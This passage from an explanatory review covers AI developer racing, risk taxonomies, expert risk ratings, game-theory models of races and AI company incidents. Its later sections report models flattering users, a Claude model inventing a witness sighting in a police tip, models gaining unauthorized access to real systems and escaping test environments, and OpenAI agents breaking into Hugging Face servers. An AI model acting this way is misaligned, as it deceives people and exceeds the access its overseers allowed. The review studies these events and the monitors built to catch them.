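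One person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The true share of taxonomies that list racing could easily be several points higher or lower than 21%. Either way, it is a substantial minority.

### No place for a badly run developer

None of the 24 categories covers failures inside a developer. Slattery and colleagues define "governance failure", the closest category by name, as inadequate regulation and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development". Another category, on systems that lack capability or robustness, includes undetected bugs and design oversights, but it treats them as faults in the system and doesn't cover why nobody at the company caught them.

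Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's "organizational risks" must therefore have been hard to place. Slattery and colleagues' tables list categories for each document but not for each risk, so one has to infer the placement by elimination. They mark the paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, under six categories. Disinformation, weapons and power centralization match its section on malicious use, competitive dynamics matches the AI race, and AI systems with goals of their own match rogue AIs. Only governance failure remains, so organizational risks probably went there, if the coders placed them at all. Readers would expect that heading to cover weak laws, not failures inside a company, such as sending test reports to a manager who has left.

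Actual cases of organizational failure would be classified by the harm they caused. The voice-cloning tool that shipped because nobody read the report would count as fraud. A leaked model would probably count as a security vulnerability, and the GPT-2 run with the flipped sign as a lack of robustness.

This gap matters because the list is meant for practical use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* recommends it as a common frame of reference for developers, auditors, regulators and others. Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the categories as a checklist when reviewing a design. An auditor who worked through all 24 categories would find racing but no entry on whether employees can safely report a problem.

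The later studies also have this gap. The 272 experts rated how dangerous racing is but were not asked to rate organizational failure.

### How the experts rated racing

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which experts answered the same questions over three rounds. Experts gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read the others' responses and could then change their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the rest, and repetition helps resolve disagreements caused only by misreading a definition. The method doesn't help much if the experts all share the same mistaken belief.

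Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise. For each one, they estimated how likely various levels of harm were between late 2025 and late 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The upper part of the scale looks like this:

| Level | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
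| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A loss of $50 billion seems to fall between the last two levels. The scale also covers harms that are hard to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, which would rank as catastrophic.

The experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

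| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

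Racing shares first place for mean severity, but three of the other four have a higher chance of catastrophe. This is possible because mean severity averages over all five levels. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, then

$$\text{Mean severity} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k$$

Suppose an expert gives one risk probabilities of 0%, 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% for levels 1 to 5, and another risk 10%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 25%. Both have a mean level of 3.5, but the second is two and a half times as likely to end in catastrophe. The experts, then, seem to have thought that racing was less likely than weapons to cause the worst outcomes and more likely to cause serious harm short of them.

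The order within the table means little because the intervals overlap a great deal. The intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different group of experts, not how far the experts as a whole might be from the truth.

### What the 16.6% means

A 16.6% chance of catastrophe within five years is alarming, and Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would consider even 10% intolerable. But the threshold for "catastrophe" is lower than the word suggests, because a risk can reach it by either causing a million deaths or costing $100 billion, and the second is much easier to imagine. An expert who counted paper losses could have called the trillion-dollar flash crash of 2010 a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm.

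Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are for much worse events, since a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people to count. They argue that their own results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, but they also say the percentages summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated against real events.

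It is also unclear which harms the experts counted under racing. Suppose a company skips its tests to beat a rival, and terrorists use the resulting model to build a biological weapon. This case fits the definition of competitive dynamics because the company raced, but it also fits the definitions of weapons and of dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues admit that the last two overlap. Slattery and colleagues had avoided the problem by filing each risk under one heading, but the experts were judging future harms, and the definitions they read included no rule for deciding which heading to count the deaths under.

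Some double counting therefore seems likely. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts mentioned race pressures and first-mover advantages as things that enable the most severe risks. An expert who rated weapons with a race in mind has already included some of the harm from racing, so the percentages in the table can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated, and they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

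Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most from the full list, and competitive dynamics wasn't among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Perhaps people who study racing take it more seriously than other experts do, which would have raised its severity score, since only they rated it. Or perhaps, when people name what worries them, they think of a weapon before they think of the competition that led someone to build it in a hurry.

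### Why mitigations helped so much

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance that racing would lead to catastrophe fell from 16.6% to about 7%. The estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities fell by about as many percentage points, but they started higher and both ended at 12%. Racing went from being one of the worst risks to falling below the 10% reference level that Saeri and colleagues use.

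They offer three possible explanations for the larger falls. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on reducing them may already have begun, or risks with higher ratings may have more room to fall. The last explanation doesn't account for racing, which started with a lower rating than weapons and fell just as far.

The wording of the scenario may explain more, because it assumes that organizations and governments make a reasonable effort. Terrorists and hackers won't join that effort, so the risk from weapons remains. But companies and governments are the ones racing, so assuming that they all behave reasonably removes much of the race. It also leaves out the hard part, which is getting them all to do so at once.

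Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the scenario short to avoid anchoring the experts on a figure such as a share of national income, so some experts may have pictured a few voluntary standards and others an international treaty. The 7% is therefore weak evidence that racing would be easy to stop, but it suggests that experts don't regard the danger as fixed.

Experts gave the makers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a similar share. Saeri and colleagues see racing as the same collective action problem that Anthropic describes, so they conclude that voluntary action by companies won't be enough and suggest regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. They also note that competition crosses borders, while most current laws apply within one country.

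### What large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines whether big companies publicly mention any of these risks. The sample was the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Searches of the companies' websites produced nearly 14,000 results. A language model screened them, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each document. This left 539 documents, including an annual report from every company.

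A language model then looked for passages that acknowledged one of the 24 risks, and people checked its answers for every company and risk. A company acknowledged a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant to it, even if it didn't describe a response. The team also invited the companies it could reach to correct the results, and sixteen replied.

None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.9%, which reflects a single company in a random sample of the other 900. Each company in that sample counts as nine so that the sample represents all 900.

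The top 100 included thirteen developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. None of the thirteen acknowledged racing, though they acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 across the top 100. Eleven acknowledged discrimination, and two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals.

| Risk | Share of taxonomies that list it | Share of the top 100 companies that acknowledge it |
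|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 35% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 0% |
| False information | 37% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 0% |

These are the five risks that the experts rated most severe. No company in the top 100 acknowledged racing or power centralization, though power centralization appears in about twice as many taxonomies as racing. The small number of taxonomies that mention racing therefore can't fully explain why companies ignore it.

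Companies mostly acknowledge risks that could cost any large firm money, such as cyberattacks, fraud, and discrimination that leads to lawsuits. Saeri and colleagues found that companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts had judged their sector vulnerable to it. Each step up the five-point vulnerability scale raised the chance by about seven percentage points. It made no apparent difference whether the experts considered a company responsible for dealing with the risk. Severity also had no clear relationship with acknowledgement. The rank correlation between them was −0.16, but with so few risks to compare, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.28.

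Companies do write about competition as a business risk. According to earlier research that Saeri and colleagues cite, the AI risks in American companies' annual filings are mainly legal and competitive. A company that warns investors it might fall behind in AI is describing the pressure to race. To count under competitive dynamics, it would also have to say that this pressure could lead companies to release something unsafe, a danger that falls mostly on other people.

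### What the zero leaves out

The zero shows that large companies don't mention the danger of racing in the documents that investors, customers and regulators usually read. People who work for them may still have noticed it, since annual reports are a poor place to look for private opinions. The plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, warns of a race to the bottom. Either the search missed that paper or the team didn't treat it as a statement by the company.

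Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose a risk without acting on it. They finished most of their search in February 2026, and some companies have probably published more since. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both this study and the expert survey and reviewed their designs. Some of the MIT group's other funders were among the 200 companies. Saeri and colleagues say no funder influenced the results.

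Some evidence suggests that disclosure could change what companies do. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Saeri and colleagues propose similar reporting for AI, in which every large company would report on a few common risks and add others based on its sector and its role in building or using AI. A rule based on roles could require developers to say how competition affects their releases. But racing is harder to report than emissions because it has no agreed unit, so a developer could comply just by writing that it takes safety seriously.

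Under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme, organizations report how they manage AI risk. Its May 2026 version has more precise questions than the first, but Saeri and colleagues note that organizations still aren't asked which risks they face. A developer could therefore complete the form without naming any risks.

Saeri and colleagues selected companies by market value, so their largest omission is developers without listed shares, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Including Anthropic, at least, would probably have changed the result, because its published policy warns that the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace for everyone else.

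## Does racing make developers less careful?

Saeri and colleagues asked experts how much harm racing might do, but the definition they gave the experts already assumed that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems. Economists and political scientists have explored that assumption with mathematical models, and two researchers paid volunteers to race each other in an experiment. What AI companies have done also provides evidence.

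### A race between two teams

The usual starting point is a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

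$$\text{Score} = c - s$$

The team with the highest score builds its AI. The AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e = 1$. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others will do.

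Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

If both teams know these numbers, B would drop every precaution to win, because it dislikes A's success as much as a disaster. That would give B a score of 1.2. To stay ahead, A can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability $x$ wins with probability $x - s$ and, if it wins, succeeds with probability $s$. It maximizes $s(x - s)$ by setting $s$ to half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6, so A still wins, but the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

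If neither team knows even its own capabilities, both choose complete safety. Cutting a few precautions would make a team slightly more likely to win but would also spoil some of the races it would have won anyway, and with these numbers the gain never exceeds the loss.

Knowing a rival's progress is dangerous in this example because A and B are close. If A had 1.8 and B had 0.5, B couldn't catch up even without precautions. A would see this and choose complete safety, whereas in ignorance it would have chosen 0.9 and run a 10% risk. But over all the capabilities that two such teams might have, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from lopsided ones. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average chances of disaster:

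| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Same as the top row, but capabilities up to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same as the top row, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps because the team that is behind has more to lose. With enmity of 0.5, A could afford a safety level of 0.6 in the first example. B could then win only by dropping its own level below 0.3, and a 30% chance of success is worth no more to B than half the value of A's 60% chance. The third row shows what happens when skill matters less, so that skipping precautions can make up for a larger share of any gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. (More teams don't always make things worse.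 If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field is more likely to have a skilled winner, who can afford to be careful.)

The model assumes that racing makes developers careless, so it can't show that this is true. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, and a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so every disaster is due to the race. The model does identify conditions that make a race worse, but some of them depend on details of the model.

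Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, changed one of them. In their version the higher score only makes victory more likely. If A leads B by $d$ points, A's chance of winning is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m d)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives A a 57% chance when $m$ is 1 and a 95% chance when $m$ is 10. In a race that depends largely on luck, skipping precautions buys less, and public knowledge of everyone's capabilities turns out to be safer than private knowledge. The original result survives only in highly decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems a fair description of most new language models.

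### Racing without cutting corners

A developer can also make AI more dangerous by hurrying, even if it skips no tests. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every company spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research, whatever its rivals do, and chooses only how much to spend on making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of it cuts the danger from all later models by nearly two thirds at each stage. A company that moves faster therefore reaches the dangerous stages with less safety knowledge.

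In this model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend 25% on safety instead, without slowing any of them down, would lower that chance only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

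These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and set the strength of competition so that companies in the model would race at a speed he had chosen beforehand. The mechanism still matters for reading the evidence, because an inspector who checked only whether a company had completed its tests might find nothing wrong with one that was racing.

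### When competition doesn't lower safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about competition between companies that use AI. In the paper's economic model, one company provides a language model and several competing businesses build products on it. The businesses could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such accidents damage an agency's reputation or lead to penalties. The agency can make them rarer by collecting data and training its chatbot further.

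Competition then gives each agency an extra reason to invest in safety. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. The industry gains nothing when customers switch agencies, so the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. Suppose two agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the accident rate. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency would aim for about 29% more safety data than would maximize their joint profit.

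Adding competitors doesn't always help, because competition also shrinks each agency's profits, and with them the benefit of cutting accident costs. With the same numbers, going from two agencies to five would reduce each agency's target by about a fifth, unless the model provider made up the difference. The provider, whose position is closest to that of a company like OpenAI, may invest too little because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with its customers when they bargain over fees.

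Tsoy's model differs from *Racing to the Precipice* in how safety affects a company's chance of winning. Tsoy's agencies lose no time by making their chatbots safer, and they bear the harm from their own accidents, so safety helps them compete. In the older model, a team loses its lead by being safer, and a disaster hurts the other teams as much as the one that caused it. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and concentrates on everyday errors, so the result is a good reason to expect competing companies to fix chatbots that insult customers, but not much of a reason to expect them to guard against rare disasters that mostly harm other people.

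A disaster can also be so bad for the companies themselves that competition no longer drives them to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed $g$, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can strike and permanently end both companies' profits.

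A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both companies slow from top speed to the safe speed, each gives up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, because it loses some of its own progress but also escapes some of its rival's. If the leader slows down alone, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$, which is more. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and three outcomes are possible:

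| Risk of disaster | What self-interested companies do |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | They race |
| $\lambda$ between the two values | They may race or keep to the safe speed, depending on what each expects of the other |
| $\lambda$ above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Keeping to the safe speed is stable, and racing no longer is |

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, for example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off at the safe speed, but both will race if each expects the other to. Even when the risk is high, a leader that is already far ahead of safety prefers to press on, because it would have to wait so long for safety to catch up.

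This argument holds only if companies believe the disaster could happen and expect that it would ruin them. They also have to notice quickly when a rival speeds up. If companies develop models in secret and reveal them only on release, one company can build a large lead before the others respond. At intermediate levels of risk, companies will then hold back only if the delay before rivals respond is short.

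Fudenberg and Koh find that information about rivals helps, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it hurts. The main reason seems to be that teams in the older model choose a safety level once, so they can only respond to information about a close race by taking more risk. Companies that can keep adjusting can use the information to check that a rival has slowed down. For AI policy, this suggests that telling competitors how capable one another's AI systems are may be dangerous on its own but useful as part of an agreement to slow down.

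Trust matters as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which each company can suspect that its rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both companies race until a disaster occurs, even when both are rational and would rather stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

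### Volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment in which each participant played a company racing one other participant to develop a technology. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and analyzed the choices of 338.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

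Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a "setback", which wiped out their earnings from it. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The groups differed only in this maximum.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always choose Safe | Expected points if both always choose Unsafe |
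|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

The two right-hand columns are calculated from the rules, using an average race of nine rounds. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would do slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so the participants' choices don't look reckless. In the other groups, two players who always chose Unsafe would both do worse than if they had always chosen Safe, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

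This is probably partly because a tiny lead was worth so much. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win outright. Even in the 90% group, that player could expect about 99 points instead of 59, and the rival would get fewer than 9.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they raced, and they found no sign of this. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. The difference was small to moderate and only just reached statistical significance against the 60% group.

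The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This looks like a race to the bottom, with each player's risk-taking provoking the other's. But the size of the link depends on the method. Among participants whose own last choice had been Safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in one analysis but only 1.3 times as high in another, which allowed for the possibility that some pairs were less careful than others throughout. The smaller effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

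The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That pattern was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). A simpler version controlled for the players' last choices but assumed that race position had the same effect regardless of those choices. In that version, participants who were *ahead* tended slightly toward Unsafe.

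The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival. Unsafe development paid more per round, so a participant working alone for a fixed prize might have chosen it just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they kept the competition constant and varied only the risk. Their results therefore suggest how people behave within a race, but can't show whether the race made them less careful. Real developers could be less careful than these volunteers, because an AI disaster would hurt others too, whereas the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk. They could also be more careful, because unlike volunteers playing for a few pounds, they have engineers who might object, regulators to answer to and reputations to lose.

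### What developers have done

Some companies have given up safety for speed. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake, and Microsoft rushed out its chatbot. In both cases, someone cited competition as a reason at the time, so these cases are better evidence of the effects of racing than a product that turned out badly in a crowded market.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case from outside AI. During the race to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that such a disaster was improbable, but some stayed worried until after the first test explosion. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Germany was not close to winning, and Albert Einstein later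 said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The race didn't prevent the safety check, but it made people willing to accept doubts that they might otherwise have taken time to settle.

AI executives say they are in a similar position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. These answers fit the models in which each company would slow down if the others did. They are also convenient, because they let an executive favor caution without having to act on it.

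But competition doesn't always override safety concerns. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI gave up the launch during a close contest with Anthropic and Google, which a simple account of racing wouldn't predict.

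Tsoy's model may explain the decision better than Armstrong's. Customers who let an AI agent send their email and spend their money would soon notice if it deceived them or exceeded its instructions, and they would blame OpenAI. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model whose faults could hurt its business. It is weaker evidence of how developers handle dangers that customers wouldn't notice.

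Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a stronger example of restraint, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The danger is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because one company's restraint hardly changes it. Similarly, in Gan's model, if one company adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a common rule.

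None of these cases shows how careful the same company would have been without rivals. The sample is also skewed, because a company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, while one that shortens its tests will usually keep quiet unless an employee talks or something goes wrong.

### Can companies race to the top?

Some people in the industry hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safest. Amodei describes one version, in which recruits' interest in Anthropic's safety practices led rival companies to consider adopting them too. This can happen without an agreement between companies if a leader's safety practices give it some advantage that others want.

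*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers some support for the idea that racing makes developers less careful. In its model, companies divide their resources between speed and safety. If one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This is probably because a cautious rival is less of a threat, so the others have less need to hurry. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private companies.

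Without such a commitment, companies in the same model each put a larger share of their resources into speed as the number of companies grows. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid this outcome because they see each other's moves and respond, whereas those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose only once.

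Whether one developer's caution makes its rivals more careful therefore depends on whether they believe it will last. Rivals can easily verify a six-week delay, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything afterward. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Concern for reputation can also make companies less careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists a better reputation among the advantages of being first, along with data, talent and customers who find it hard to switch. Competing for these advantages can lead companies to keep cutting safety until even the winner barely benefits. A company known for caution may attract recruits and nervous customers, but a company known for having the best model will attract many more people if they can't tell which is safer.

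Buyers can see whether a chatbot is rude or an agent spends money without permission, but not easily whether a developer has protected its model's weights from thieves or looked hard enough for signs of deception. Competition on safety should work best for the faults buyers can see, and a developer under pressure has most to gain by saving time on precautions they can't easily see.

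## Do failures inside AI companies cause accidents?

AI companies have published accounts of several of their own accidents, which are more direct evidence about organizational risks than space shuttle and reactor accidents. For each one, we can ask who knew about the problem beforehand, what the company decided, and whether a technical fault alone would explain the outcome.

### The update that flattered its users

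On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in training. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

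That explains why the model flattered people, but not why OpenAI released it. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the test results and user feedback over its testers' impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

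The numbers looked good partly because no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", while tests for deception mainly tracked progress. So this case also shows how a narrow list of risks can affect a company's decisions. OpenAI had a routine way to stop a launch over misuse, but not over a model that encouraged ordinary users to make bad decisions.

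OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems, even when the metrics look fine and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The software developer Simon Willison found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025), the report engineers write after a service goes down. The comparison is fair, except that OpenAI was investigating itself. Its account doesn't mention a deadline or a rival's launch, but the company had little reason to disclose either if there was one.

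### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out, and one page had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a perpetrator. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

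A technical fault explains much of this incident, since a better-behaved model wouldn't have invented a sighting. But people at Anthropic had decided to let the model act on real websites. Its instructions, also written by people, barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but in the company's words they "did not rule out form submissions".

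The delay is harder to blame on the model. Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police, who put the delay at two months, called it "unacceptable". Their complaint covered both detection and reporting. Anthropic's monitoring was weak if staff took most of that time to notice the tip, but if they noticed early and told nobody outside the company, the problem was communication.

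The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later. In others, Claude models reached systems or data they had no permission to use, and some cases involved government agencies' websites. The cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

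Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, which are also better evidence about organizations. In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were attacking a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A more suspicious model might have realized that its targets were real and stopped. But changing the model would not have corrected the initial mistake, which people at both organizations made.

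Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August because they were collecting records to show METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator. They then found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic followed up with a much larger search, of 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as serious.

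Anthropic also built a tool that detects when a model tries to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tool blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found several misconfigured environments that models had taken advantage of, though without compromising any outside system. High-reliability organizations study near misses like these. The new tool probably wouldn't have caught the false tip, however, because that model was supposed to be online.

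### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation.

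This dismissal is relevant to safety culture, which depends partly on whether people can talk about problems without fear of punishment. But it wasn't an accident, so it can't show that organizational failure causes accidents.

OpenAI said that its firings of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

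The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and in social media posts:

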